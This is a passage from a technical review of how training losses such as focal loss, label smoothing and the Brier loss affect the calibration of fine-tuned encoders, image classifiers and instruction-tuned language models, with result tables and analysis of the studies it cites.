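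That reasoning makes it puzzling that Xiao and colleagues report a competitively low ECE for focal loss on all three tasks, both in-domain and out-of-domain. On confident correct predictions, focal loss with γ = 3 shrinks the gradient much more than the Brier loss does, so FLSD-53 should have produced more underconfidence. It did so in the Tree-LSTM on film-review sentences and in the BERT model that Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned on 20 Newsgroups. A chart of ECE cannot resolve the puzzle because it does not show whether a model is over- or underconfident.

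They also preferred focal loss because it did best at separating in-domain from out-of-domain inputs. Their measure, FAR95, is the share of in-domain predictions with confidence below a threshold that only 5% of out-of-domain predictions exceed, so lower is better. It depends only on how the model's predictions rank by confidence, so a badly calibrated model can do well on it. Even with the best loss, the share stayed fairly high for sentiment and inference.

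Overall, they recommended combining focal loss with temperature scaling and a large version of ELECTRA, an encoder pre-trained to spot replaced words. But they compared the losses only on BERT-base and tested each recommendation separately, so the study does not show how well the combination works.

Model size affects how much overconfidence a loss has to correct. Dan and Roth (2021), in *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*, compared BERT models of different sizes. Xiao and colleagues confirmed their main conclusion on five families of encoders, finding that larger models were slightly worse calibrated in-domain and better calibrated out of domain. The exception was SWAG, where the larger models were clearly better calibrated in-domain too. Chen and colleagues consider their results inconsistent with the view that larger pre-trained models are better calibrated.

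### Small training sets and the Brier loss

Kim and colleagues chose much smaller datasets, reasoning that scarce data makes miscalibration worse. The datasets were 20 Newsgroups, SST2 (the two-class Stanford Sentiment Treebank) and TREC, a set of questions in six categories. They trained on each full dataset and on a random tenth of it, which contained between 490 and 910 examples. The table gives RoBERTa's ECE in percentage points, averaged over five runs, with accuracy in brackets.

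| Training data | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Brier loss | Brier loss with entropy penalty | Brier loss with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, all | 2.41 (97.40%) | 2.06 (97.28%) | 1.80 (97.04%) | 1.35 (97.28%) | 1.41 (96.92%) |
| SST2, all | 4.13 (94.35%) | 3.75 (94.21%) | 2.95 (94.48%) | 3.21 (94.97%) | 2.78 (94.34%) |
| 20 Newsgroups, all | 9.51 (86.00%) | 9.81 (86.14%) | 7.06 (86.06%) | 6.75 (85.77%) | 6.76 (86.15%) |
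| TREC, a tenth | 4.08 (94.04%) | 3.37 (93.84%) | 2.69 (93.24%) | 2.48 (93.84%) | 2.32 (93.52%) |
| SST2, a tenth | 7.42 (91.23%) | 6.03 (91.16%) | 7.15 (89.48%) | 5.68 (90.32%) | 5.56 (91.15%) |
| 20 Newsgroups, a tenth | 11.37 (76.58%) | 11.36 (76.39%) | 7.21 (75.74%) | 6.62 (76.13%) | 6.57 (75.83%) |

A version of the Brier loss had the lowest ECE in every row. The gains were clearest on 20 Newsgroups, which has by far the largest test set (7,500 messages). TREC has only 500 test questions, and the cross-entropy model trained on all the data got about 13 of them wrong, so differences of half a point there mean little.

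With a tenth of the data, the Brier loss alone lowered accuracy on every dataset. On SST2, accuracy fell by 1.75 points while ECE improved by less than 0.3. This could be because the Brier gradient makes models learn slowly from confident mistakes, which would matter more when training lasts only a few hundred steps. Adding label smoothing recovered nearly all the lost accuracy on SST2 but little on the other two datasets. With all the data, the Brier loss lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

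Kim and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty based on accuracy, which led them to β = 0.001 for the entropy penalty. With cross-entropy, a value this small sets no practical limit on confidence, because the loss reaches its minimum only at a logit gap of about 1/β, or 1,000. As expected, the penalty changed RoBERTa's ECE by no more than 0.1 points on the full datasets. It has more influence with the Brier loss, whose gradient fades much sooner as confidence rises. With two classes, the same β then limits confidence to about 0.998. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about entropy penalties strong enough to affect cross-entropy.

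The same may be true of label smoothing. On the full 20 Newsgroups data, RoBERTa trained with label smoothing had an accuracy of 86.14% and an ECE of 9.81 points. If it was overconfident in every confidence bin, its average confidence was about 96%. Under the α/K convention, the training target for the correct class on this 20-class task is 0.905 with α = 0.1 and 0.953 with α = 0.05. Average confidence on test data is unlikely to exceed the training target, so α was probably 0.01, which is too small to make much difference.

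The Brier loss was not always the best choice, even within this study. For BERT on the full 20 Newsgroups data, label smoothing lowered ECE from 9.98 to 6.42 points, while the Brier loss alone lowered it to 7.25. On SST2, BERT's ECE was 5.19 with cross-entropy, 5.09 with label smoothing and 5.18 with the Brier loss, so neither alternative helped much.

Kim and colleagues also followed RoBERTa through training on a tenth of the data. With cross-entropy, the test NLL first fell and then rose, and the weights near the output grew larger than with the other losses. Mukhoti and colleagues had seen both effects in image networks, so fine-tuning for ten epochs on a small dataset can cause the same kind of overfitting. Changing the loss only partly corrected the problem. On the full 20 Newsgroups dataset, the Brier loss with an entropy penalty reduced ECE from 9.51 to 6.75 points. Training on blends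 of examples and averaging the predictions of several models reduced it further, to 3.67.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies contradict each other on two points. Label smoothing made in-domain calibration much worse in Desai and Durrett's experiments but usually improved it slightly in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The Brier loss led to good calibration in Kim and colleagues' experiments but poor calibration in Xiao and colleagues' experiments.

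Desai and Durrett may disagree with Xiao and colleagues about label smoothing less than it seems. Both teams fine-tuned BERT on SWAG with α = 0.1 and nearly the same number of examples. Xiao and colleagues ranked the losses on in-domain and out-of-domain results together. If we average Desai and Durrett's six BERT results in the same way, cross-entropy has an ECE of 6.0 points and label smoothing 6.5. The difference is so small that a few changes in the test sets or the length of training could reverse the order.

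The most likely remaining explanation for the conflict with Kim and colleagues is that their cross-entropy models were much more overconfident. An overconfident model's ECE cannot exceed its error rate, so ECE divided by error rate shows how close the model is to maximum overconfidence. The table gives this ratio for BERT fine-tuned on the full training sets.

| Dataset | Training examples | Accuracy, cross-entropy | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE as a share of the error rate | Change in ECE with label smoothing |
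|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 549,368 | 90.04% | 2.54 | 26% | +4.58 |
| QQP | 363,871 | 90.27% | 2.71 | 28% | +3.62 |
| SWAG | 73,547 | 79.40% | 2.49 | 12% | +7.52 |
| TREC | 4,900 | 97.24% | 2.44 | 88% | −0.36 |
| SST2 | 7,000 | 91.26% | 5.19 | 59% | −0.10 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 9,100 | 85.45% | 9.98 | 69% | −3.56 |

Smoothing raised ECE for Desai and Durrett's models (the first three rows), which had shares of at most 28%, and lowered it for Kim and colleagues' models (the last three), which had shares of at least 59%. The temperatures that Desai and Durrett fitted to their cross-entropy models support this reading. They were furthest from 1 on QQP (1.34 for BERT and 1.39 for RoBERTa), where smoothing raised ECE the least, and closest to 1 on SWAG (0.99 and 1.10), where it raised ECE the most. SNLI was in between on both. With only three tasks, which also differ in the number of classes,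 this pattern is suggestive but not conclusive.

Task accuracy does not explain why label smoothing hurt calibration on some datasets but not others. BERT was about equally accurate on SNLI and SST2, but smoothing added more than four points of ECE on SNLI and none on SST2. Smoothing hurt calibration most on SWAG, where accuracy was lowest, even though limiting confidence should cause the most underconfidence in very accurate models.

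The SNLI model was less overconfident than the 20 Newsgroups model despite making far more updates, so the number of training steps does not explain the difference either. Three epochs on SNLI at BERT's batch size of 16 take about 103,000 steps, while ten epochs on 20 Newsgroups take about 5,700. But the SNLI model saw each of its roughly half a million examples at most three times, so it had less opportunity to fit each label individually, which is how cross-entropy produces overconfidence.

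The choice of α probably explains why the gains in Kim and colleagues' experiments were often small, but not why the results improved rather than worsened. An α of 0.01 would have done little harm to Desai and Durrett's models, but it can't improve the calibration of a model that is already calibrated.

An experiment by Kohli (2026) helps separate the effect of dataset size from that of overconfidence. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base, a newer encoder than BERT and RoBERTa, on only 2,179 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI. Label smoothing should have helped here if small datasets always favoured it. The table gives the average ECE over five runs, measured against the majority label. It also gives the underconfidence that minimising the smoothed loss would produce in an otherwise calibrated model with the same 76.9%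 accuracy.

| α | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured ECE (points) | 3.6 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 20.1 |
| Implied underconfidence (points) | 0 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 8.7 | 13.1 | 21.8 |

ECE rose with every increase in α, much as the minimiser implies. Kohli's cross-entropy model needed a temperature of only about 1.05, so it had almost no overconfidence to correct. This is probably because the encoder had already learned the same task from several large datasets, and Kohli trained for at most five epochs and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. Label smoothing is therefore useful on a small dataset only if the model trains on it long enough to become overconfident.

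The same explanation works less well for the Brier loss. Xiao and colleagues had at least 25,000 training examples per task and used early stopping, so their BERT models probably had little in-domain overconfidence for the Brier loss to remove, whereas Kim and colleagues' models had plenty. This difference accounts for the Brier loss's poor in-domain results, but by the same logic focal loss should have done even worse. It is consistent with the cancellation account for the Brier loss and label smoothing, but doesn't explain the success of FLSD-53. Temperatures for all five of Xiao and colleagues' models would test it directly.

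*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), a study of language models that train repeatedly on their own outputs, warns that if the starting model is overconfident, almost any method that lowers confidence will improve raw calibration error, even one that leaves the model badly underconfident. It recommends measuring changes in temperature from a calibrated starting point. Desai and Durrett's in-domain tests started from nearly calibrated models, but Kim and colleagues' tests did not.

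### Which labels count as correct

The choice of reference labels can also change whether label smoothing appears to improve or worsen calibration. ChaosNLI has 100 annotations for each sentence pair, and the annotators often disagree. Suppose 62% of them choose "entailment", meaning that the second sentence follows from the first. A model that gives entailment a probability of 0.62 matches the annotators exactly. But standard ECE compares the model's confidence with how often it picks the majority label, so if it picks that label on nearly all such pairs, it looks severely underconfident.

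Kohli therefore also compared the predicted probability of each class with the share of annotators who chose it. This calibration error fell from 9.0 points with cross-entropy to 6.4 with smoothing at α = 0.1 and 5.0 at α = 0.3, although standard ECE rose in both cases. Cross-entropy on majority labels had made the model more confident than the spread of human opinion justified, and smoothing partly corrected this.

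Label smoothing did not make the model's uncertainty match the annotators' disagreement more closely. The correlation between the entropy of its predictions and the entropy of the annotators' answers was 0.49 with cross-entropy and between 0.45 and 0.49 with smoothing at every α. Training on the distribution of the annotators' answers raised the correlation to 0.64 and gave the lowest error against the annotators, 3.1 points, but its standard ECE was 9.8. When people disagree on a task, researchers have to decide whether confidence should predict the majority label or the distribution of opinions before they can say which loss calibrates better.

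### Several labels per text, and newer encoders

Focal loss has done well in a recent comparison on a different task, multi-label classification, where a text can have any number of labels. Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned encoders for this task in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*. The model predicts yes or no for each label separately, so it outputs one probability per label instead of a softmax over all labels, and the usual loss is binary cross-entropy for each label.

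Most labels do not apply to most texts, so ordinary ECE would almost entirely reflect easy negative decisions with probabilities close to zero. Henning and colleagues instead put positive and negative decisions in separate bins, take the unweighted average of the calibration error over the bins for each label, and then average over labels.

The table gives their results for BERT on RCV1, a collection of news articles with 103 topics, averaged over five runs. It shows this adapted ECE in percentage points and the macro F1 score, which measures how well a model finds the right labels, with rare labels weighted the same as common ones.

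| Training method | Adapted ECE | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 7.8 | 67.8 |
| Cross-entropy with all positive labels weighted up equally | 9.0 | 68.7 |
| Cross-entropy with positive labels weighted by class frequency | 14.8 | 67.2 |
| Cross-entropy with extra copies of texts with rare labels | 9.4 | 68.7 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 5.4 | 68.7 |

Focal loss was the only method that improved both measures, and it lowered the calibration error for frequent, medium-frequency and rare labels. The weighted losses probably raised the error because they shift the optimal prediction away from the true probability. For instance, if each positive example counts twice, the optimal prediction for a true probability of 0.2 is 0.33.

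With γ = 2 and two outcomes per label, focal loss also moves the optimal predicted probability a long way towards 0.5, so it could lower the calibration error only if cross-entropy had left the model clearly overconfident. That is plausible, because the researchers trained for up to 50 epochs on about 20,000 articles and stopped earlier only after ten epochs without improvement on held-out data. They found similar patterns on MIMIC-III, a set of hospital notes with 8,930 possible medical codes. These results don't show that γ = 2 would suit a three-epoch run on a large dataset.

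Henning and colleagues also tested ModernBERT, a recent encoder that can process 8,192 tokens at once, on the hospital notes. A version of BERT with medical pre-training did better on the development data despite processing much less of each note, so they used it as the base for their more specialised model.

There is still little evidence on newer encoders. Kohli tested label smoothing on DeBERTa-v3, but only on one small, ambiguous dataset and without focal or Brier loss. There still seems to be no comparison of all these losses on ModernBERT that tunes them equally and reports whether each model is over- or underconfident. Practical advice has concentrated on correcting calibration after training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which covers encoder-based classifiers, calls temperature scaling the simplest and most effective way to do this.

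## Results on vision foundation models and instruction-tuned language models

In fine-tuned text encoders, losses that lower confidence mostly improved calibration when cross-entropy had left the model overconfident and worsened it when cross-entropy had left the model calibrated. Image classifiers and large language models follow much the same pattern, although a language model chooses among tens or hundreds of thousands of classes at every step.

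### Image classifiers on unfamiliar images

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks with five losses: cross-entropy, focal loss, label smoothing (α = 0.05), an entropy penalty (β = 0.1), and label smoothing combined with the entropy penalty. Each task had out-of-domain test images. For example, they trained some classifiers on photographs and tested them on drawings, and trained others on images from one mammography scanner and tested them on images from different scanners.

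For each task, the researchers trained six networks from scratch and fine-tuned four foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on broad collections of data. DINOv2 and MAE were pre-trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with captions. For the four medical tasks, the researchers added BioMedCLIP, which was pre-trained on biomedical images and text.

Among the networks trained from scratch, smoothing combined with the entropy penalty gave the lowest out-of-domain ECE on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On two tasks with everyday photographs, the combination's ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Neither smoothing nor the penalty alone performed as consistently well. Accuracy was nearly the same whichever loss was used.

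The combination may have performed best simply because it lowers confidence the most. With two classes, the loss on an example the network can fit is lowest at a confidence of 0.975 with smoothing alone and 0.964 with both. Smoothing alone with an α of about 0.07 would also put the minimum at 0.964. Roschewitz and colleagues fixed the strength of each method across all tasks, so their results don't show that the two penalties complement each other.

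Lower confidence suits out-of-domain images, where accuracy is usually lower, but it can leave a model underconfident in-domain. With fine-tuned foundation models, the combined loss gave the best out-of-domain calibration on six of the eight tasks but worsened in-domain calibration on three of those six. Desai and Durrett had found a similar trade-off for BERT and RoBERTa trained with label smoothing. Roschewitz and colleagues also saw it when they averaged the predictions of three classifiers. Averaging already lowers confidence wherever the classifiers disagree, and training them with the combined loss as well improved out-of-domain calibration on every task but often raised in-domain ECE.

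Pre-training improved calibration more consistently than any of the losses did. Fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated out of domain than networks trained from scratch, even when those networks were corrected after training with a method designed for out-of-domain data. The gap was largest in the Brier score, which also reflects the foundation models' higher accuracy. Model size does not explain the improvement. A vision transformer that started from DINOv2's weights was better calibrated than one of the same size trained from scratch, and among the networks trained from scratch, the larger ones tended to be worse calibrated.

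The effect of a loss can also depend on the type of image. *MVC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical vision-language models, reports that its own calibration loss gave slightly better Brier scores than cross-entropy on photographs of the retina, almost the same scores on X-rays and slightly worse scores on tissue slides.

### Language models as classifiers over a vocabulary

A language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and turns the logits into probabilities with a softmax. Predicting the next token is therefore classification, with one class per token. Instruction tuning continues this training on pairs of instructions and good answers, so that the model learns to carry out requests. If the instruction takes up the first m of N tokens, the loss is the cross-entropy summed over the answer:

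$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=m+1}^{N} \log p(x_j \mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1})$$

Researchers usually measure a language model's calibration by asking it multiple-choice questions and comparing the probabilities of the options. Suppose the model gives the tokens A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.54, 0.18, 0.06 and 0.02, with the remaining 0.20 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. Dividing the four probabilities by their sum, 0.80, gives 0.675, 0.225, 0.075 and 0.025. The model's answer is A, with a confidence of 0.675, and ECE is calculated as it is for any four-class classifier.

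In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) fine-tuned three models on three instruction datasets (Alpaca, Tulu3 and OpenHermes), with and without label smoothing over the vocabulary. The table shows their ECE in percentage points on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. Each cell lists the value for ordinary cross-entropy first, then the value for smoothing with α = 0.1.

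| Model | Alpaca | Tulu3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 13.4 → 9.4 | 9.6 → 2.8 | 7.1 → 1.4 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 11.3 → 7.3 | 5.0 → 1.2 | 3.8 → 1.6 |
| Gemma2-2B | 34.3 → 12.5 | 34.1 → 2.0 | 35.3 → 1.6 |

Label smoothing also lowered ECE in every comparison on HellaSWAG and ARC-Easy. For models tuned on Alpaca, the HellaSWAG figures for Mistral-7B and Gemma2-2B are identical, so one set is probably a copying error. Accuracy never changed by more than 1.1 points. With Tulu3, it fell from 65.1% to 64.6% for LLaMA3-8B and from 53.3% to 53.1% for Gemma2-2B.

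Gemma2-2B's calibration had the most room for improvement. With cross-entropy on Tulu3, its ECE was 73% of its error rate, compared with 14% for LLaMA3-8B. Label smoothing also improved LLaMA3-8B's calibration, although it had worsened the calibration of BERT models with a similar ratio of ECE to error rate.

### Calibration before and after instruction tuning

Huang and colleagues showed with reliability diagrams that instruction-tuned models were more overconfident than the pre-trained models they were tuned from. In a follow-up, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and tested the models on GlobalMMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages. The table gives the ECE they reported for models tuned on Tulu3.

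| Model | English: base | English: tuned | English: tuned, α = 0.1 | All languages: base | All languages: tuned | All languages: tuned, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 3.2 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 5.1 | 18.5 | 4.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.2 | 11.0 | 9.5 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0 | 9.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 3.8 |

Instruction tuning raised confidence even in languages absent from the tuning data. In Yoruba, for instance, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same. Applying label smoothing to the same instruction data reduced this overconfidence, even without examples in Yoruba.

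Smoothing helped on average, but not in every case. For Mistral-7B tuned on Alpaca, smoothing at α = 0.1 raised ECE in Amharic from 14.4 to 20.4 points, and α = 0.2 raised it to 32.1. In English, α = 0.2 lowered the same model's accuracy from 54.4% to 46.9%. On MMLU-ProX, a harder test with up to ten options per question, Llama-3.1-8B tuned on OpenHermes averaged 25.9% accuracy without smoothing and 35.0% with it. Smoothing alone is unlikely to have caused such a large increase, so the two training runs may have differed in other ways, such as the learning rate.

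Instruction tuning did not always harm calibration either. On MMLU-ProX, the ECE of Mistral-7B fell from 15.0 points to 13.2 after tuning on OpenHermes and to 12.9 after tuning on Tulu3. The harm also varied in size between similar experiments. Gemma2-2B tuned on Tulu3 had an ECE of 34.1 points on MMLU in the 2025 paper, but 17.4 on the English questions in the 2026 paper.

Other researchers disagree about whether cross-entropy fine-tuning causes the overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several earlier papers that attribute it to both supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) concludes from experiments on Qwen3-4B that minimising cross-entropy (maximum-likelihood training) produces calibration, while optimising a reward produces overconfidence. The different starting models may explain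 the difference. Huang and colleagues started from base models that were mostly well calibrated, so tuning had little to improve. *Know When You're Wrong* started from an instruction-tuned model, and it recommends supervised fine-tuning after reward training to repair calibration.

### How smoothing over a vocabulary reaches the answer options

Label smoothing over the full vocabulary barely limits an instruction-tuned language model's confidence on multiple-choice questions, so the usual explanation that it works by capping confidence does not apply. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. With α = 0.1, the target is 0.90 for the correct token and about 0.0000008 for each of the others. If the correct answer to a four-option question is B and the model matches this target exactly, its probability for B, normalized over the four options, is above 0.99999. Smoothing over the four options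 alone would limit it to 0.925.

Smoothing also barely changes the optimum when the answer is uncertain. If the true probabilities are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, the smoothed targets are 0.72 and 0.18, and dividing them by their sum gives 0.8 and 0.2. Over a large vocabulary, smoothing therefore avoids the underconfidence it causes in classifiers with few classes, but the optimum does not explain why overconfidence fell.

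The effect probably comes from the overall size of the logits. Smoothing penalises the average gap between the largest logit and all the others, most of which belong to tokens that make no sense in context. A network can narrow these gaps by scaling down all its logits, which also narrows the gaps between the logits for A, B, C and D. Smoothing would then act like a temperature above 1. This is an inference from the formula, and comparing the logits of smoothed and unsmoothed models would test it.

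Huang and colleagues offer a different explanation, arguing that smoothing keeps a classifier's features varied. They cite a theorem that bounds out-of-domain error in terms of how varied the features are, and earlier work in which fine-tuning made features less varied. But they did not measure how varied the features were, and in the image networks of Müller and colleagues, smoothing made the features within each class less varied, forming tighter clusters.

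Smoothing over answer options requires questions with a known correct option, so *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) left label smoothing out of its experiments with Alpaca, whose instructions have no such labels. Smoothing over the vocabulary does not have this limitation, because it needs only the next token of a good answer.

Label smoothing can take a lot of memory when a model has a large vocabulary, though not when it has a classification head with only a few classes. Efficient implementations of cross-entropy avoid storing a logit for every vocabulary token at every position, but many of them don't support smoothing, which also needs the sum of all the logits. Huang and colleagues wrote a GPU program that processes the vocabulary in blocks and keeps only running totals. For 8,192 tokens and Gemma2-2B's vocabulary of about 256,000, it computed the smoothed loss and its gradients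 using 1,164 MB, compared with 28,000 MB for the standard PyTorch version and 16,000 MB for a compiled one. It took 73 milliseconds, compared with 105 for the standard version and 62 for the compiled one.

### An entropy bound for small models

Label smoothing helped some small models much less. When Huang and colleagues tuned Llama 3 models with one, three and eight billion parameters on the same data, calibration improved less in the smaller models. They argue that a small model with a large vocabulary cannot become very confident, so smoothing has little overconfidence to correct.

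The vector h that enters the model's final layer has D entries, and D is smaller in smaller models. If no entry exceeds σ_h in absolute value, the length of h is at most σ_h√D. The final layer multiplies h by a matrix that can stretch a vector by a factor of at most σ_C, so the length of the logit vector is at most ρ√D, where ρ = σ_C σ_h.

Among all logit vectors of this length, the least spread-out prediction comes from one high logit and equal, lower logits for every other token. The gap between them is

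$$g = \rho\sqrt{D}\,\sqrt{\frac{|V|}{|V|-1}}$$

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The softmax gives the top token a probability of 1/(1 + (|V| − 1)e^(−g)). The entropy of this prediction is the lower bound:

$$H[p] \;\ge\; \log\bigl(1+(|V|-1)e^{-g}\bigr) + \frac{g\,(|V|-1)\,e^{-g}}{1+(|V|-1)e^{-g}}$$

For a large gap, the bound grows roughly in proportion to |V| and shrinks exponentially with √D. A larger vocabulary spreads the remaining probability over more tokens, and a longer vector h allows a larger gap. The table, calculated from the formula, gives the highest probability any token can reach.

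| ρ | D = 2,048, 128,256 tokens | D = 2,048, 256,000 tokens | D = 4,096, 128,256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.9994 |
| 0.5 | 0.99998 | 0.99996 | above 0.99999 |

The bound is correct, but it matters only if ρ is very small. If the final layer's weights were random with a standard deviation of 0.02, a common starting value, σ_C would be about 8 for the model in the first column. If the entries of h are around 1, ρ is also about 8, and the minimum entropy is practically zero. Trained weights are not random, but ρ would have to be less than a tenth of that for the bound to limit confidence noticeably.

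Even a tight bound on probabilities over the whole vocabulary would do little to limit confidence on multiple-choice questions. In the first cell of the table, no token can have a probability above 0.06. But the logit gap between the top token and each of the others is still about 9, so the model's confidence among four options could be 0.9996.

Gemma2-2B is also a counterexample to the general argument. Its vector h has only 2,304 entries and its vocabulary is one of the largest, yet it was the most overconfident of the three models in the main comparison. Huang and colleagues attribute this to logit softcapping, which they say lowers the entropy bound and so allows overconfidence. In Gemma 2, softcapping replaces each logit z with 30 tanh(z/30), which leaves small logits almost unchanged but reduces a logit of 40 to about 26. By their own formula, smaller logits raise the bound, as they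 correctly say of a temperature above 1. Softcapping should therefore make overconfidence harder, and the reason for Gemma2-2B's overconfidence remains unclear.

The practical part of their argument doesn't depend on the bound. Label smoothing can only correct overconfidence, so it should help less when a small model is not overconfident.

### Language models fine-tuned for a single task

Researchers who fine-tune a language model to answer one kind of question use it much like an ordinary classifier. Wang and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on questions a model can already answer makes it overconfident, so they designed CogCalib, which adds a calibration penalty only on those questions and uses ordinary cross-entropy for the rest. CogCalib treats a question as known if its cross-entropy is below a threshold, which it updates during training to best separate the questions the model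 gets right from those it gets wrong.

The table gives results for Llama3-8B, fine-tuned with LoRA. Each cell has the ECE in percentage points, with accuracy in brackets. In Winogrande, the model chooses which of two nouns a sentence refers to, and in BoolQ, it answers yes-or-no questions about a passage.

| Task | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing on known questions | Margin-based smoothing on known questions | Entropy penalty on known questions |
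|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 11.20 (84.80%) | 2.50 (85.60%) | 3.70 (86.20%) | 7.30 (86.20%) |
| ARC-Challenge | 16.50 (81.40%) | 4.80 (81.60%) | 4.20 (81.70%) | 7.40 (81.60%) |
| Winogrande, 580 examples | 20.50 (78.00%) | 8.90 (80.10%) | 9.40 (79.20%) | 7.00 (80.30%) |
| Winogrande, 2,258 examples | 14.80 (84.50%) | 4.10 (84.50%) | 3.10 (84.70%) | 1.00 (84.70%) |
| BoolQ | 9.54 (90.09%) | 1.97 (90.15%) | 2.36 (89.63%) | 7.68 (89.54%) |

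With cross-entropy, the ECE was between 74% and 96% of the error rate, so these models were close to maximum overconfidence. One would therefore expect large gains from lowering their confidence. Label smoothing on known questions also lowered ECE on OpenBookQA from 20.91 to 7.55 points for Llama2-13B and from 25.85 to 9.61 for Mistral-7B.

Accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues applied the penalty to all questions, or to a random set as large as the known set, instead of only to known questions. They traced the drop to questions the model had not yet learned. Zhou, Li and colleagues had identified a likely mechanism in image networks, where label smoothing still pushes down the correct class's logit when the model picks the wrong class.

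For the model tuned on OpenBookQA, the entropy penalty gave a higher ECE than label smoothing in-domain, but a lower one on four out-of-domain groups of MMLU subjects. On psychology questions, ECE was 23.38 points with cross-entropy, 14.75 with label smoothing and 9.51 with the entropy penalty. The entropy-penalised model was probably underconfident in-domain, because its ECE was 7.30 points there but 2.80 on ARC-Challenge, where its accuracy was seven points lower.

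LoRA itself can change calibration as much as the loss does. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI, with a single run per setting. Full fine-tuning gave an average confidence of 0.96 and an ECE of 1.8 points, while the larger of two LoRA versions gave 0.80 and 14.9 points. The LoRA model was almost certainly underconfident, since overconfidence would imply an accuracy of only about 65%. Label smoothing or focal loss would probably have made the underconfidence worse. *HypeLoRA* (2026) found that neither method was consistently better calibrated on other tasks. For RoBERTa-large, LoRA had the lower ECE on QNLI and MNLI, and full fine-tuning had the lower ECE on SST2 and RTE. Practitioners therefore can't assume that a model fine-tuned with LoRA is overconfident.

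Tests of losses on language models fine-tuned as classifiers have concentrated on smoothing and entropy penalties, and few researchers seem to have tried focal loss or the ordinary Brier loss. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a version of the Brier loss for a different purpose, teaching a model to state its confidence as a number. If the model gives probability q_i to stating a confidence of i out of N, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

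$$\ell(q, y) = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i \Bigl(y - \frac{i}{N}\Bigr)^2$$

If answers of a certain kind are right 80% of the time, the expected loss is lowest when the model always states the confidence closest to 80%. The loss trains this stated confidence directly, while the probabilities of the answer options can remain miscalibrated.

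## Whether the choice of loss still matters after temperature scaling

Most alternatives to cross-entropy lower a model's confidence during training, while temperature scaling lowers it afterwards by dividing the logits by a single number. If a new loss beats cross-entropy only before scaling, users can get the same benefit by training with cross-entropy and then scaling. A fair comparison therefore requires fitting a temperature for every model before comparing their calibration.

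### What a single temperature can correct

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, give this comparison a theoretical basis. The split into calibration and refinement that applies to the Brier loss also holds for any other proper loss, and for a classifier f they write it as

$$\mathrm{Risk}(f) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(f) - \min_g \mathrm{Risk}(g \circ f)}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\min_g \mathrm{Risk}(g \circ f)}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

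Here g is any function that turns one predicted distribution into another. The calibration error is the amount by which the best g would reduce the loss. It is similar to the post-processing gap of Błasiok and colleagues, except that they restrict which functions g can be. The refinement error is the loss that remains, and it is low when the predictions distinguish the classes well. Applying a function g after training can remove calibration error but cannot reduce refinement error.

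Temperature scaling divides the logits for every input by the same number. Berta and colleagues prove that this removes all the calibration error of a linear classifier in an idealised task with two equally common classes, whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions of the same shape. But it can't fully correct a model that is overconfident on one group of inputs and underconfident on another, as in the first section's example. The temperature that minimises NLL there, about 1.23, lowers NLL from 0.435 to 0.428 and ECE from 5 points to 4.3, while correcting each group separately would lower NLL to 0.420. A training loss that prevented such uneven errors would therefore be useful even with temperature scaling.

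The distinction between calibration and refinement also affects when to stop training. Guo and colleagues saw a network's test error fall while its NLL rose, and Berta and colleagues explain that calibration and refinement are usually best at different epochs. They recommend fitting a temperature after every epoch and keeping the epoch with the lowest validation loss after scaling, which can be a late one where a cross-entropy model is already overconfident. For two image networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, this method gave a lower test NLL than choosing the epoch by unscaled loss and scaling at the end. It also helped on most tabular datasets with at least 10,000 examples, but the results on smaller ones were noisy.

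### The case against lowering confidence during training

In *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021) argue that losses that lower confidence make a model harder to calibrate afterwards. They compared cross-entropy with label smoothing, focal loss and an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute logits to the loss. They trained a ResNet-32 on three image datasets and a convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups, five times per setting. The table gives the average ECE in percentage points before and after temperature scaling, with the temperature in brackets.

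| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | L1 penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03 → 0.72 (1.82) | 1.84 → 1.35 (1.11) | 1.85 → 1.22 (1.12) | 1.01 → 0.80 (1.10) |
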